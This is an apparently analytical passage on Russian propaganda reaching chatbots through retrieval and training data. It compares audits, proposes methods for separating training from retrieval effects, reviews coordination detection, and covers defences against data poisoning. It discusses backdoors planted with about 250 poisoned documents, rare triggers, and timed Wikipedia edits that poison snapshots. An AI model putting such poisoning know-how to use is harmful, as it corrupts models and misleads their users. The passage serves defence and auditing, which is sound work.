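The best-known figure comes from *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. It asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread, and 33% of the answers repeated them. About six weeks later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested four chatbots for *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), partly with NewsGuard's questions, and only 5% of the answers supported the claims.

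The results from late 2026 differ even more. In a test that the Global Disinformation Index commissioned and described in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of answers. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), Greene and Shapiro put 6,000 questions to five models and found that fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with Kremlin narratives.

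| Audit | Questions | Answers | What the main figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | 450 | Repeats the claim, with or without a caution | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 questions about Kremlin-linked claims | 416 | Confirms the claim | 5% |
| GDI | Contested or false claims with little mainstream coverage | 256 | Repeats the claim, even to dispute it | About 70% |
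| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000 questions drawn from propaganda and from news | Nearly 90,000 | Agrees with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

NPR and NewsGuard reported in August 2026 that chatbots rejected about 75% of false premises. The equivalent figure in NewsGuard's March 2025 audit is 48%, the share of answers that debunked the false claim. Another 18% of answers in that audit neither repeated nor debunked the claim, so chatbots may not have repeated all of the 25% of premises they didn't reject in the 2026 test.

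### How the choice of questions changes the result

*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, compared how four chatbots answered differently worded prompts in five languages. For each of five subjects connected with the war in Ukraine, the researchers wrote a neutral question, a biased question and a request for material supporting a pro-Russian view. The chatbots cited Russian state sources in 11% of answers to the neutral questions, 18% of those to the biased questions and 24% of those to the requests.

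A third of NewsGuard's prompts, 150 in all, were written as if by a user who wanted to produce misinformation, and some of these included instructions for getting around a chatbot's safeguards. About 151 answers, or 33%, repeated a false claim. NewsGuard didn't publish separate results for the three kinds of prompt, so the hostile ones may account for much of that 33%. They don't account for all of it, since four of the ten chatbots also answered wrongly when asked simply whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump. Hostile prompts are a fair way to test how useful a chatbot is to a propagandist, but they are little help in judging what ordinary users see.

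A question's subject probably matters more than its wording. Three of the 13 questions that Alyukov and colleagues asked were about claims that major news outlets had widely debunked. The other ten were narrower, and five of those closely followed details in stories on Pravda sites. All 34 answers that linked to the network were responses to these ten. GDI asked only about data voids, which are subjects with few reliable pages.

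Suppose a chatbot repeated false claims in 70% of its answers about data voids and 2% of its other answers. An audit would find a rate of 9% if a tenth of its questions were about data voids, 33% if 45% were, and 70% if all were. The same chatbot could therefore produce figures close to those of Greene and Shapiro, NewsGuard and GDI. The mix of questions isn't a full explanation, because the real audits also differed in their models, dates and scoring.

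Greene and Shapiro think earlier audits overstated the problem mainly because they were too small, but a small sample makes a result less certain without biasing it upward. Their stronger objection, in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026), is that earlier auditors chose their questions by opaque methods. Greene and Shapiro generated theirs automatically from documented propaganda and from news reports, and found even lower rates for ordinary questions about Ukraine. Their results are the best available estimate of what a typical user encounters, but an average over thousands of questions can hide a high failure rate on a few obscure subjects, which GDI set out to test.

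### What counts as repeating a claim

GDI asked both models whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it hadn't. In one answer, Mistral said it had. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Ministry of Defense and said it had found no independent confirmation. Both answers repeat the claim, but they would give a reader very different impressions.

GDI also scored how each model treated the claims it repeated. The table shows those scores as shares of all answers about contested or false claims.

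| Treatment of the claim | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated it as true | 20% | 34% |
| Repeated it without judging it | 8% | 23% |
| Repeated it but flagged or contradicted it | 42% | 14% |
| Total that repeated it | 70% | 71% |

Claude's failure rate could therefore be 20% or 70%, depending on the scoring rule. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if it repeated a claim with only a warning to be cautious, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim.

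The stricter rule is defensible, because a vague warning may not help much. Among the 34 answers with Pravda links in the study by Alyukov and colleagues, about a third of those that didn't support the claim presented the sites as one side of "conflicting reports". Only one identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation. But an answer that explains why a claim is doubtful shouldn't count the same as one that endorses it.

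Some answers avoid the claim. In *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports that the think tank Demos tested chatbots with 50 claims published by a fake human rights organisation. The chatbots endorsed the material or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate in 16.6% of answers, rejected it in 52%, and discussed the subject without telling the user about the sanctioned source in 30.9%. An auditor who recorded only "repeated" or "rejected" would misclassify the last group.

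Tests should score a chatbot's citations separately from the claims in its answers. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) reports that major AI platforms cited propaganda favourable to US adversaries in most of their answers about international conflicts. But a chatbot can cite a page while rejecting its claims. In NewsGuard's audit, one chatbot correctly found no evidence that Trump had ordered the closure of a US military facility in Greece, then listed three Pravda articles making that claim among its sources.

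Chatbots also repeat claims without citing the campaign. In NewsGuard's audit, 151 of the 450 answers repeated a claim, but only 56 linked to false stories on Pravda sites, so at least 95 repeated a claim without such a link. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, Copilot supplied almost all the Pravda links, but Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported disinformation. Counting only links would have identified the wrong chatbot as the main source of those answers.

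### The dispute over grooming and data voids

Researchers use "LLM grooming" to mean publishing text online so that AI systems will pick it up. NewsGuard applies the term to both training and retrieval, while Alyukov and colleagues mainly discuss training, so they are partly answering different questions.

Alyukov and colleagues argue that grooming should have led chatbots to refer to Pravda sites in answers to many kinds of question. They found such references only on narrow subjects, which suggests that the chatbots used the sites because they had few other sources. A user would receive a false answer only if they asked a very specific question about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards failed. Alyukov and colleagues also warn that people running Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, so researchers who overstate the threat may be helping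 them.

NewsGuard's best reply is that a campaign can create the data void it fills. Sadeghi, who edits NewsGuard's work on AI and foreign influence, gives an example in *AI and Data Voids* (2025). Russian state media circulated a story about Jepp Hansen, supposedly a Danish F-16 pilot killed in a Russian strike in January 2025. Denmark's military denied that it had an F-16 instructor of that name, but several chatbots repeated the story because hardly anything else online mentioned him. By contrast, reporters had covered the Bucha massacre extensively, and nearly all the leading chatbots correctly identified it as a Russian atrocity.

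So data voids and deliberate manipulation are compatible explanations. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target voids, but doubt that the Pravda network does, because it republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. This is a good argument about the network's methods, but it doesn't rule out influence through training. The links in a chatbot's answer usually come from retrieval, so their distribution is weak evidence of what the model learned. Planted training text should also work best where little other text contradicts it, so false answers should be more common on obscure subjects whether the influence comes through retrieval or training.

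There is also little evidence that the network itself made much difference. Sadeghi says that by May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated Russian claims, citing other propaganda sources instead. She sees this as a sign that the claims had saturated the web. It also suggests that the chatbots might have repeated the same claims without the Pravda network, which copies its material from other outlets. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest, because it sells AI companies a service that supplies debunked claims and tracks the sites that spread them.

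GDI tried removing the sources by giving Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. The number of answers that drew on those sites in search fell from 30 of 34 to one. A similar number of answers agreed with the false claim either way (10 and 13 of 34), but the test was too small to detect a modest effect.

A stronger test of retrieval is to publish a page and check whether chatbots use it. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) created 56 data voids, published one page for each, and questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. Material from the pages, or a link to them, appeared in 31% of answers. The figure was 42.3% when the page was on an established site or the researchers had submitted a new site to search engines. Only 26.8% of the material that the chatbots cited or used came with a warning. Asking sceptically helped only slightly.

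Because Guerra and colleagues controlled the pages, they could trace the chatbots' answers to those pages. Their results make retrieval from data voids the more likely explanation for most of the false answers in the audits, whether or not someone filled the voids deliberately.

### Separating training from retrieval

An auditor can separate the influence of training data from that of web search by asking the same model the same questions with search on and off. With search off, a false claim can come only from the model's weights or from the wording of the question.

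Comparing chatbots before and after they gained search is a poor substitute. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that ten chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of answers in August 2024 and 35% a year later. NewsGuard attributes the rise to web search, but the share of questions the chatbots declined to answer also fell from 31% to zero. Among the questions they answered, the rate of repeating false claims rose from 26% to 35%, so about half of the overall increase came from answering more often. The chatbots apparently also debunked more of the false claims, 65% compared with 51% a year earlier.

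The test also needs a comparison set, because a model may accept a claim it has never seen before if the question takes the claim for granted. Suppose an auditor is investigating Rosamund's fertiliser campaign. Half of the questions use false claims that the campaign spread, such as that the fertiliser cures black spot. The other half use equally plausible claims that the auditor invented and never published. The results might look like this:

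| Share of answers that repeat the claim | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| Claims spread by the campaign | 12% | 40% |
| Claims invented by the auditor | 10% | 11% |
| Difference | 2 points | 29 points |

In this example, retrieval accounts for nearly all of the campaign's visible effect. With 200 claims in each group, chance could easily produce the two-point difference found with search off. Without the invented claims, the auditor might have taken the 12% as evidence of poisoned training data.

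Claims that the campaign first published after the model's training data ended make an even better comparison, as in a text-completion test. For example, GDI asked about the village of Volnoye. Russian state media reported its capture in July 2026 and Mistral repeated the claim in August, so the model almost certainly found it through retrieval. The auditor should also include some obscure true claims, to catch a model that scores well by rejecting everything unfamiliar.

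Search can also hide an effect of training. A model that has learned a false claim may still answer correctly if it finds a reliable page that contradicts the claim. Such a model would do worse when tested with search off, and its users would risk getting the false claim whenever the search failed.

Ordinary questions belong in a separate group from questions that name the product. A gardener is more likely to ask "How do I treat black spot?" than "Does Rosamund cure black spot?", and only the first question shows whether the model mentions the product unprompted. Combining the two groups into one percentage would repeat the confusion between the published audits.

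For every answer, the auditor should record separately:

1. whether the chatbot searched, and which pages it read;
2. whether the answer contains the claim;
3. whether it endorses the claim, reports it neutrally, disputes it or declines to answer;
4. whether it links to the campaign's sites.

The pages a chatbot reads matter because the links it cites don't show all of them. GDI found that Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations.

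Turning search off usually requires using a developer's programming interface instead of the public chatbot, and the two can behave differently. OpenAI objected to the Demos test on these grounds, noting that the model was available only through that interface and had since been retired. An auditor can answer this objection by also asking the public chatbot the questions that were tested with search on.

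Repeating each question is necessary because answers vary. Mistral answered the Volnoye question eight times, and its answers ranged from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact. But repeated answers add less information than new questions. If an auditor asks n questions r times each, the number of independent answers they are worth is roughly

n × r / (1 + (r − 1) × ρ)

where ρ measures how alike the answers to the same question are, from 0 (no more alike than answers to different questions) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.5, asking 16 questions eight times each produces 128 answers but is worth only about 28 independent ones. Asking 128 different questions once would be much more informative about the campaign as a whole.

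Large tests need software to score the answers, which can introduce another bias. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* describes an Estonian benchmark in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored answers from 60 models, and Anthropic's Claude models ranked highest. Disinformation experts validated the judge, and the ranking may well be right, but having people score a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them would help rule out bias towards Claude models.

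### Why a false answer can't identify its source

If a model repeats the campaign's claims far more often than the comparison claims, even with search off, it probably learned them in training. But its answers don't show where the claims came from. As with the RT article that Llama 3.1 completed, the source could be any site that reposted the story, or even a fact-check that quoted it before correcting it. Asking the chatbot doesn't help, because its weights hold no record of where it learned a claim.

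Auditing a chatbot's answers can't establish on its own that a false answer came from planted training text. Maristany de las Casas acknowledges that limited access to data makes it impossible to tell whether grooming is happening on a large scale. Accurate answers don't prove that the training data was clean either, because post-training may have hidden a false belief and ordinary questions won't activate a backdoor.

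To trace the answer to the campaign, an investigator also has to find the campaign's text in the training corpus and show that it affected the answer. Showing the effect requires training two versions of a model, one with the campaign's documents and one without, and asking both the same questions with search off. Waight and colleagues ran a similar comparison when they gave Llama 2 extra training on Chinese state media. Only the developer of a commercial model has the corpus needed to do this properly. The developer could start with small models to keep the cost down.

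## Finding coordinated text when the campaign is unknown

Investigators can trace the Pravda network through a corpus because they know its websites. A developer who has never heard of a campaign has no domain, text or claim to search for, but can still look for coordination, meaning accounts or documents that resemble one another more than independent ones should.

### Signals of coordination

Most of the methods come from research on social media. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, assume that honest users act more or less independently, so they treat surprising similarity between accounts as evidence of coordination, although honest users' accounts can also be similar.

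| Signal | What a campaign does | What honest people do |
|---|---|---|
| Shared timing | Posts from many accounts within minutes | React to the same news |
| Shared links | Promotes one obscure site | Pass on a popular article |
| Near-identical text | Pastes one message many times | Press a "share" button that fills in the text |
| New accounts | Registers accounts in batches | Join during a major event |
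| Common targets | Edits the same article or praises the same brand | Share a hobby |
| Writing style | Has one person or AI model write everything | Follow a house style |

Pacheco and colleagues used timing to find groups of Twitter accounts that were promoting cryptocurrencies, apparently to raise the price before selling. In another test, they looked for accounts that had posted the same sequence of hashtags on the same day. The largest group had 404 accounts, all posting through an app that sent President Trump a message whenever someone died from gun violence. The accounts were certainly coordinated, but using a campaign app does not make an account a sockpuppet.

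A combination of signals is stronger evidence of coordination than any one of them. The survey *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024) points out that two people are less likely to match by chance on several actions than on one. Two gardeners may well link to the same shop, but they are unlikely to do it in the same words and within five minutes of each other.

### Building a network of accounts

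The usual method turns these similarities into a network:

1. Choose a signal, such as shared links, and leave out accounts with too little activity to compare.
2. Record which account posted which links, giving rare links more weight than popular ones.
3. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is.
4. Connect the pairs whose similarity is above a threshold.
5. Treat each connected group as a possible campaign and have someone read its posts.

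A common weight for a link is log(N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that posted the link. The similarity of two accounts is then

s = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the weights of link i for the two accounts, or zero if an account did not post it. This is a weighted version of the score that Waight and colleagues used to compare documents, and it also runs from 0 to 1.

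Suppose that of 1,000 accounts, 500 link to a popular gardening site, 100 to a weather service, 20 to a botanical society and five to Rosamund's shop. With logarithms to base 10, the weights are 0.30, 1.00, 1.70 and 2.30. One of Rosamund's sockpuppets links to the gardening site and the shop, and another links to those two sites and the weather service. An honest gardener links to the gardening site and the botanical society.

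| Pair of accounts | Similarity without weights | Similarity with weights |
|---|---|---|
| Rosamund's two sockpuppets | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| First sockpuppet and honest gardener | 0.50 | 0.02 |

The weights barely change how much the sockpuppets resemble each other, but they almost eliminate the gardener's resemblance to them, which came from a site that half of all accounts link to.

### Choosing a threshold

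In three of their five case studies, Pacheco and colleagues kept only the 0.5% or 1% of connections with the highest similarity. A strict threshold like this reduces false accusations but misses more of the campaign. It also keeps a fixed share of connections even when there is no campaign, so a person still has to check the results.

*Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020) criticises fixed thresholds as arbitrary, because coordination is a matter of degree. Its method raises the threshold in steps and tracks how the groups change. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024) describes searching many combinations of thresholds for those that leave tightly connected groups. Pacheco and colleagues also suggest a statistical test, which they had not yet tried. An investigator would shuffle the links among accounts many times and see how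 often chance alone produced the observed similarity.

Researchers can rarely check their thresholds, because they don't know which accounts belong to a campaign. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (Luceri, Pantè and colleagues, 2023) tested detection methods on 9,663 accounts that Twitter had linked to government campaigns and 158,822 ordinary accounts that had used the same hashtags. Its main measure was the AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random campaign account above a random ordinary one. A perfect method has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

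Thresholds from earlier research gave average AUCs of only 0.47 to 0.61, depending on the signal. Tuning them using Twitter's labels raised the averages to between 0.52 and 0.72. Similar text was the weakest signal in both cases.

One reason is that campaigns use different tactics. For each campaign, the table shows the share of accounts that each signal linked to at least one other account. The last column combines these three signals with two others, rapid retweets and hashtag sequences.

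| Origin of campaign | Shared links | Same retweets | Similar text | Any of five signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 77% | 58% | 32% | 84% |
| Cuba | 44% | 94% | 73% | 97% |
| Egypt and UAE | 89% | 76% | 81% | 96% |
| Iran | 61% | 62% | 64% | 87% |
| Russia | 94% | 59% | 90% | 97% |
| Venezuela | 91% | 85% | 77% | 96% |

Luceri and colleagues got better results by combining all five signals into one network and ranking accounts by how central they were, with an average AUC of 0.83. An account is central if it resembles many other well-connected accounts, even if no single resemblance is strong. A classifier trained on the combined network found 70% of the campaign accounts, and 95% of the accounts it flagged were campaign accounts. This implies it wrongly flagged roughly 0.2% of ordinary accounts.

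### Fake-review buyers on Amazon

*Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* applies the same idea to products. The researchers compared about 1,500 products whose sellers they had seen buying reviews on Facebook with 2,714 competing products. They linked products that shared reviewers. Honest sellers' reviews come from millions of customers, but sellers who buy reviews share a much smaller pool of willing reviewers, so their products cluster together.

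The researchers trained a classifier on 80% of the products and tested it on the rest. Using only the network, it caught 80% of the buyers and wrongly flagged 16% of the competitors. With the reviews' text, images, ratings and timing added, it caught 83% of the buyers and wrongly flagged 12% of the competitors. Using only the reviews' text, it caught 56% of the buyers and wrongly flagged 7% of the competitors. Some of the flagged competitors may have bought reviews outside the Facebook groups, so the true rates of false alarms could be lower.

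The network is also harder to disguise than the text. Rosamund can ask its reviewers to write differently, but to stay out of the cluster it would have to find reviewers who don't work for other sellers.

The researchers then tried the method without any labels on all 65,000 products in Amazon's Home & Kitchen category. They used software to sort the products into 20 groups by their network features and other data. Two groups with 3.4% of the products contained about 70% of those that the trained classifier flagged as buyers. This is weaker evidence than the first test provided, because the classifier relied heavily on the same network features, so its results would tend to match the grouping even where both were wrong.

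Outsiders can do similar work without Amazon's private data. *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* (2026) reports a method that recovered 92.2% of the recruited reviewers that researchers had independently identified. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews it found, 87 were for products that sellers had advertised in the Facebook groups. The other 13 may be errors, or the sellers may have recruited reviewers elsewhere.

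### Sockpuppets and hoaxes on Wikipedia

In 2024, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue tested whether the meaning of edits could reveal sockpuppets. For *Identifying Sock-Puppets on Wikipedia*, Prieto Chavana, Inskip and colleagues collected 13,483 revisions to 48 articles about Ukraine. Wikipedia had blocked 855 of the 1,988 editors, including 322 for using sockpuppets.

A language model converted the text before and after each change into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The researchers averaged these numbers for each editor and grouped editors with similar averages into 176 clusters. They examined the 30 clusters with the highest shares of blocked editors and found six in which several accounts apparently belonged to one person. In one, seven accounts from the same range of internet addresses had repeatedly removed a link to the article on Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which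 Russian-controlled forces shot down over Ukraine in 2014.

But the clusters mostly reflected what people wrote about rather than whether they were honest. Even in the best six clusters, only 22 of the 49 editors seem to have shared an operator with someone else in their cluster. One cluster contained four blocked accounts and an apparently harmless editor who also wrote about Switzerland. The researchers had also adjusted the software to group editors who were blocked for the same reason, information that wouldn't be available for an unknown campaign. Prieto Chavana and colleagues recommend treating very similar edits as a reason to look more closely, not as proof. They don't report an error rate.

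Kumar and colleagues do give error rates for a program that identifies hoax articles. Given the same pairs of articles as the human participants, it picked the hoax 86% of the time, compared with 66% for people. People saw only the articles, while the program also had information about the author and the rest of Wikipedia. Without that information it scored 47%, no better than guessing, because the researchers had matched each set of articles for length and formatting.

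The program's most useful information was the editing history of the suspect article's author and whether the articles it linked to also linked to one another. An article about a real silver mine might link to a town, a prince and a trade route whose own articles are linked. A hoaxer can add as many links, but it is harder to choose articles that are as closely connected. The program also used earlier mentions of the subject, some of which hoaxers had apparently planted. Anonymous editors had added the first mention in 45% of cases for hoaxes and 19% for legitimate articles.

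In a separate test on equal numbers of long-lived hoaxes and genuine articles, the program was right 92% of the time, but it correctly separated hoaxes from false alarms only 76% of the time among articles that editors had already flagged.

### Campaigns that AI writes

Many of the campaigns researchers find are still crude. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) reports copied text and concentrated retweeting, despite widespread concern about more sophisticated methods. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) describes 734,173 coordinated accounts in Japanese-language discussions on X, most of them commercial. X had suspended 96.8% of the accounts. The suspended accounts were newer and posted on more rigid schedules than those still active.

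An operator with a language model can easily avoid repeating text. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested this case by adding invented AI-written campaigns to a copy of real messages from 195 public Telegram channels, so they knew exactly which channels belonged to each campaign. Each campaign had five to 20 channels, which published ten ordinary posts a day as cover and up to four posts with the campaign's message.

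| What the detector compares | When it works | AUC | When it fails | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Channels copy the message | 1.00 | Each channel rewords it | 0.36–0.53 |
| Links | Posts share a link | 1.00 | Posts have no link | About 0.5 |
| Timing | All post within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts are spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar words | Reworded posts share a distinctive name | 0.86–0.93 | Reworded posts have no distinctive name | 0.74–0.80 |
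| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One vague campaign post a day | 0.87–0.94 |

Comparing meaning worked even when half of a campaign's channels wrote in Russian and half in English. For the quiet campaigns, an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one from the campaign, despite a respectable AUC of 0.87 to 0.94. The others were ordinary channels that resembled one another more closely than the campaign's channels did, often because they relayed the same news.

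These errors were more common for some groups of channels than for others. For one quiet campaign, a threshold low enough to catch 80% of its channels also flagged 16.6% of ordinary ones. The same threshold flagged about 30% of channels with alternative views on geopolitics, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels, and no Israeli ones. Some of these groups are small, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a developer who deleted everything such a detector flagged could still remove much of what one community had written.

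The detectors also failed when Antonakaki and Ioannidis replaced the ordinary channels with AI simulations. The simulated channels resembled one another about 40 times as much as the real ones did, so the campaign no longer stood out. This probably exaggerates the problem for a training corpus, since one model wrote all the simulated text and people on the web use many different models. But as more honest text comes from AI, similarity of meaning is likely to become a weaker sign of coordination.

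Unusual consistency may be a sign that AI wrote an account's posts. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) reports that AI personas kept the same opinions and rhetoric across conversations more consistently than might be expected of people. An investigator would need many posts from the same account to check for this.

### What remains in crawled text

Much of this evidence disappears before a developer sees a page. A crawler can't record a commenter's network address or registration date. It may save a username and the comment's date if the page displays them, but text extraction can remove both or leave them mixed in with the comment. A platform might notice that 50 accounts were registered on one afternoon, but the developer would have only their 50 comments, spread across 50 unrelated sites.

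Wikipedia's public edit history supplies much of the missing information, so a developer could use account histories as Kumar and colleagues did. Review pages often show reviewers' names, which are enough to build a product network. Ordinary comments are harder to connect because the same person can use a different name on every site.

Wording and links survive best. Links may be lost when software extracts the text, but they remain in the saved page code. Public registration records also usually show when a domain was registered and through which company, even if they hide the owner's name. Forty gardening sites registered in the same week that all recommend Rosamund would deserve attention. Domain records don't help with comments on long-established sites, though.

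Crawl dates can partly replace posting times. If a claim is absent from a crawler's copies of 200 pages but appears in all the copies made a month later, someone may have planted it during that month. This works only for pages the crawler visited both times, and it can't show whether the additions came five minutes or three weeks apart.

Similarities between whole sites may be easier to find than similarities between comments. Pacheco and colleagues mention earlier work in which they linked websites posing as independent news sources by finding similar text published within a short period. Someone who plants a single comment on each of 250 sites leaves much less text to compare and is less active than any campaign in the Telegram test.

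### Finding 250 documents in a billion

Suppose a corpus has a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned. A detector catches 90% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones. Both rates sound good, but the detector returns about 225 poisoned documents and a million clean ones:

- 250 × 0.9 = 225 poisoned documents
- 999,999,750 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000 clean documents

Only about one in 4,400 flagged documents is poisoned. At a minute per document, a reviewer would need about eight years of full-time work to read all the flagged documents. For half of them to be poisoned, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 4.4 million clean documents.

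This is the base-rate problem. When the thing a test looks for is very rare, even a low false-alarm rate produces far more false results than true ones. The problem is often not apparent from published accuracy figures because researchers test on samples with many positive cases. Half of the articles in Kumar and colleagues' test, for example, were hoaxes. A detector that wrongly flagged 8% of clean documents, in line with that test's overall error rate, would flag 80 million clean documents in this corpus.

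The developer could instead delete every flagged document without reading it. This would remove only 0.1% of the clean text and leave about 25 poisoned documents, well below the 100 at which the gibberish backdoor failed in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The detector could therefore protect a model even though it is useless for proving that a campaign exists. But an attacker who expected this could plant 2,500 documents, so that 250 remained. The million deleted documents might also come largely from a few communities, as the Telegram results suggest.

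If a second detector had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, it would reduce the list to about 203 poisoned documents and 1,000 clean ones. In practice, if one detector flags a clean page, another is likely to flag it too, so the improvement would be smaller.

### Judging documents in groups

Grouping documents before judging them uses evidence that no single document contains. Suppose 1,000 documents in the corpus mention Rosamund, including the 250 planted ones. The same detector would flag about 226 of them, but only about one in a clean group of 1,000. The group stands out even though three-quarters of its documents were not planted and the reviewer can't be sure about any one of them.

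False alarms often cluster, although that comparison assumes they are scattered at random. A thousand clean pages from the same shop, for example, may share the feature that misled the detector. In the worst case, all one million false alarms might fall into 1,000 such groups. A reviewer could still read ten documents from each group in about a month, instead of taking eight years.

The method depends on grouping documents by something the attacker can't easily vary. A belief campaign has to mention the product or claim it promotes. In the usual backdoor attack, every poisoned document contains the trigger, so the developer could look for rare phrases that appear on many unrelated sites and are followed by similar text. The phrase "copper heron nine" would stand out, but a common phrase used as a trigger would not. The trigger in the method that Bouaziz and colleagues developed wouldn't stand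 out either, because it never appears in the training text. The documents in an attack meant only to make a model worse may have no common subject.

Grouping documents also makes the comparison practical. A billion documents form about 500 million billion pairs, so a detector that wrongly matched one pair in a trillion would still produce 500,000 false matches. Comparing only documents that share a rare name, phrase or link avoids most of these pairs, but it misses any campaign whose documents have no such feature in common.

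### Campaigns missing from the record

All the methods tested on real campaigns learned from campaigns that somebody had already found. Luceri and colleagues relied on Twitter's list and note that Twitter didn't fully explain how it compiled the list. Prieto Chavana and colleagues relied on Wikipedia's blocks, and Kumar and colleagues on hoaxes that editors had flagged. The Amazon researchers observed sellers directly, but only in the Facebook groups they could find.

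*Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (2024) assumes, for its evaluation, that Twitter had found every campaign on the topics it covers. This can bias the results in both directions. If the method found a real campaign that Twitter had missed, the evaluation would count it as a mistake and make the method look worse than it is. A campaign that both had missed would not count at all, which makes the method look better.

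Suppose 100 campaigns target a site and moderators find the 60 crudest. A new detector finds 54 of those 60, so its developers report that it catches 90%. If it finds only four of the 40 that the moderators missed, it catches 58% of all the campaigns. Its developers may also record those four as false alarms.

The same bias makes it hard to know how crude campaigns are, because researchers who look for copied text will find campaigns that copy text. X suspended 96.8% of the accounts in the Japanese-language study, which shows that it deals with crude accounts, but a careful operator's accounts might not have been in the study.

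Comparing two separate searches can show roughly how many campaigns both missed. Suppose one search finds 60 campaigns, another finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second search found half of the campaigns the first one found. If it also found half of all the others, there are about 100 campaigns in total, and both searches missed about 20. The true total is likely higher, because both searches probably find crude campaigns more easily.

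A developer can also add harmless test campaigns to a copy of the corpus, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis did with Telegram, and count how many of the added documents the detector finds. Because the developer knows which documents were added, missing labels don't distort the result. The test should include quiet campaigns with varied wording, and people who don't know how the detector works should write some of them. Even then, it only measures how well the detector finds the kinds of campaign that the test's writers thought of.

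## Choosing filters, collection rules and provenance records

Developers who can't find every planted document can still make it harder for such documents to reach a model. They first choose when to copy a page and which parts to copy, then which documents to discard, and finally what to record about the ones they keep.

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA) published *AI Data Security* with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance calls filtering at web scale "a best-effort endeavor" and prescribes no precise method. The agencies advise organisations not to use web-crawled data they can't check. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records can follow that advice, but the developer of a general model can't easily do without web-crawled data. About 76% of Olmo 3's training mix, for example, came from Common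 Crawl.

The agencies also recommend adding enough clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples. Five months later, Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents could plant a backdoor however much clean text was in the training data, so this advice is unreliable for backdoors with rare triggers.

### Waiting before using a wiki snapshot

An attacker who times an edit well can poison a Wikipedia snapshot with a false sentence that stays up for only a few minutes. Carlini and colleagues proposed two defenses that would require the sentence to stay up longer.

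One defence is to copy Wikipedia's articles in random order over a whole day, so that nobody can predict when a given article will be copied. Carlini and colleagues divide the average life of a bad edit (2.5 hours) by 24 hours and conclude that random ordering would protect about 89.5% of articles. Their own figures on how long bad edits last suggest that this is optimistic. Of the edits that Wikipedia's editors reverted, 10% lasted more than a day, so the snapshot would include all of those. Another 22% lasted between an hour and a day. The snapshot would include between 11% and 33% of bad edits made just as copying began, depending on how long the edits in that second group lasted. An attacker with several accounts could get more bad edits into the snapshot by repeating each one after it was reverted.

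The other proposal is to take the snapshot, hold it for a day and apply any reverts that trusted editors make in the meantime. A day's wait leaves a fifth as many bad edits as a five-minute wait, by the same survival figures. Only trusted editors' reverts are applied, because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete accurate text. This looks like the better proposal, though it would have failed on Croatian Wikipedia, where the trusted editors were protecting false history.

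The Wikimedia Foundation has apparently not adopted random timing for its snapshots. Its engineers kept the old schedule when they built the new export system, according to a note on Wikimedia Phabricator, the Foundation's public task tracker. But a developer who has a January snapshot can wait until February, use the public edit history to find edits that editors have since reverted, and remove them before training. The text will be a month older, which matters little for pretraining.

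Some pages need a longer wait than others. *Editorial governance under pressure* found that edits to Wikipedia's pages on US politicians rose sharply around major political events during the 2024 election, as did the risk that editors would revert them. A developer could hold back those pages for longer, or use the last version from before the event.

A related rule is to use only revisions that have stood for a set time, such as a week. A rarely edited article, such as one on rose diseases, would lose almost nothing. A busy article might go years without a week free of edits, so the rule would select a very old version. For busy articles, it makes more sense to check how long each sentence has stood. Neither version does much to exclude hoaxes and paid edits that have already lasted for months.

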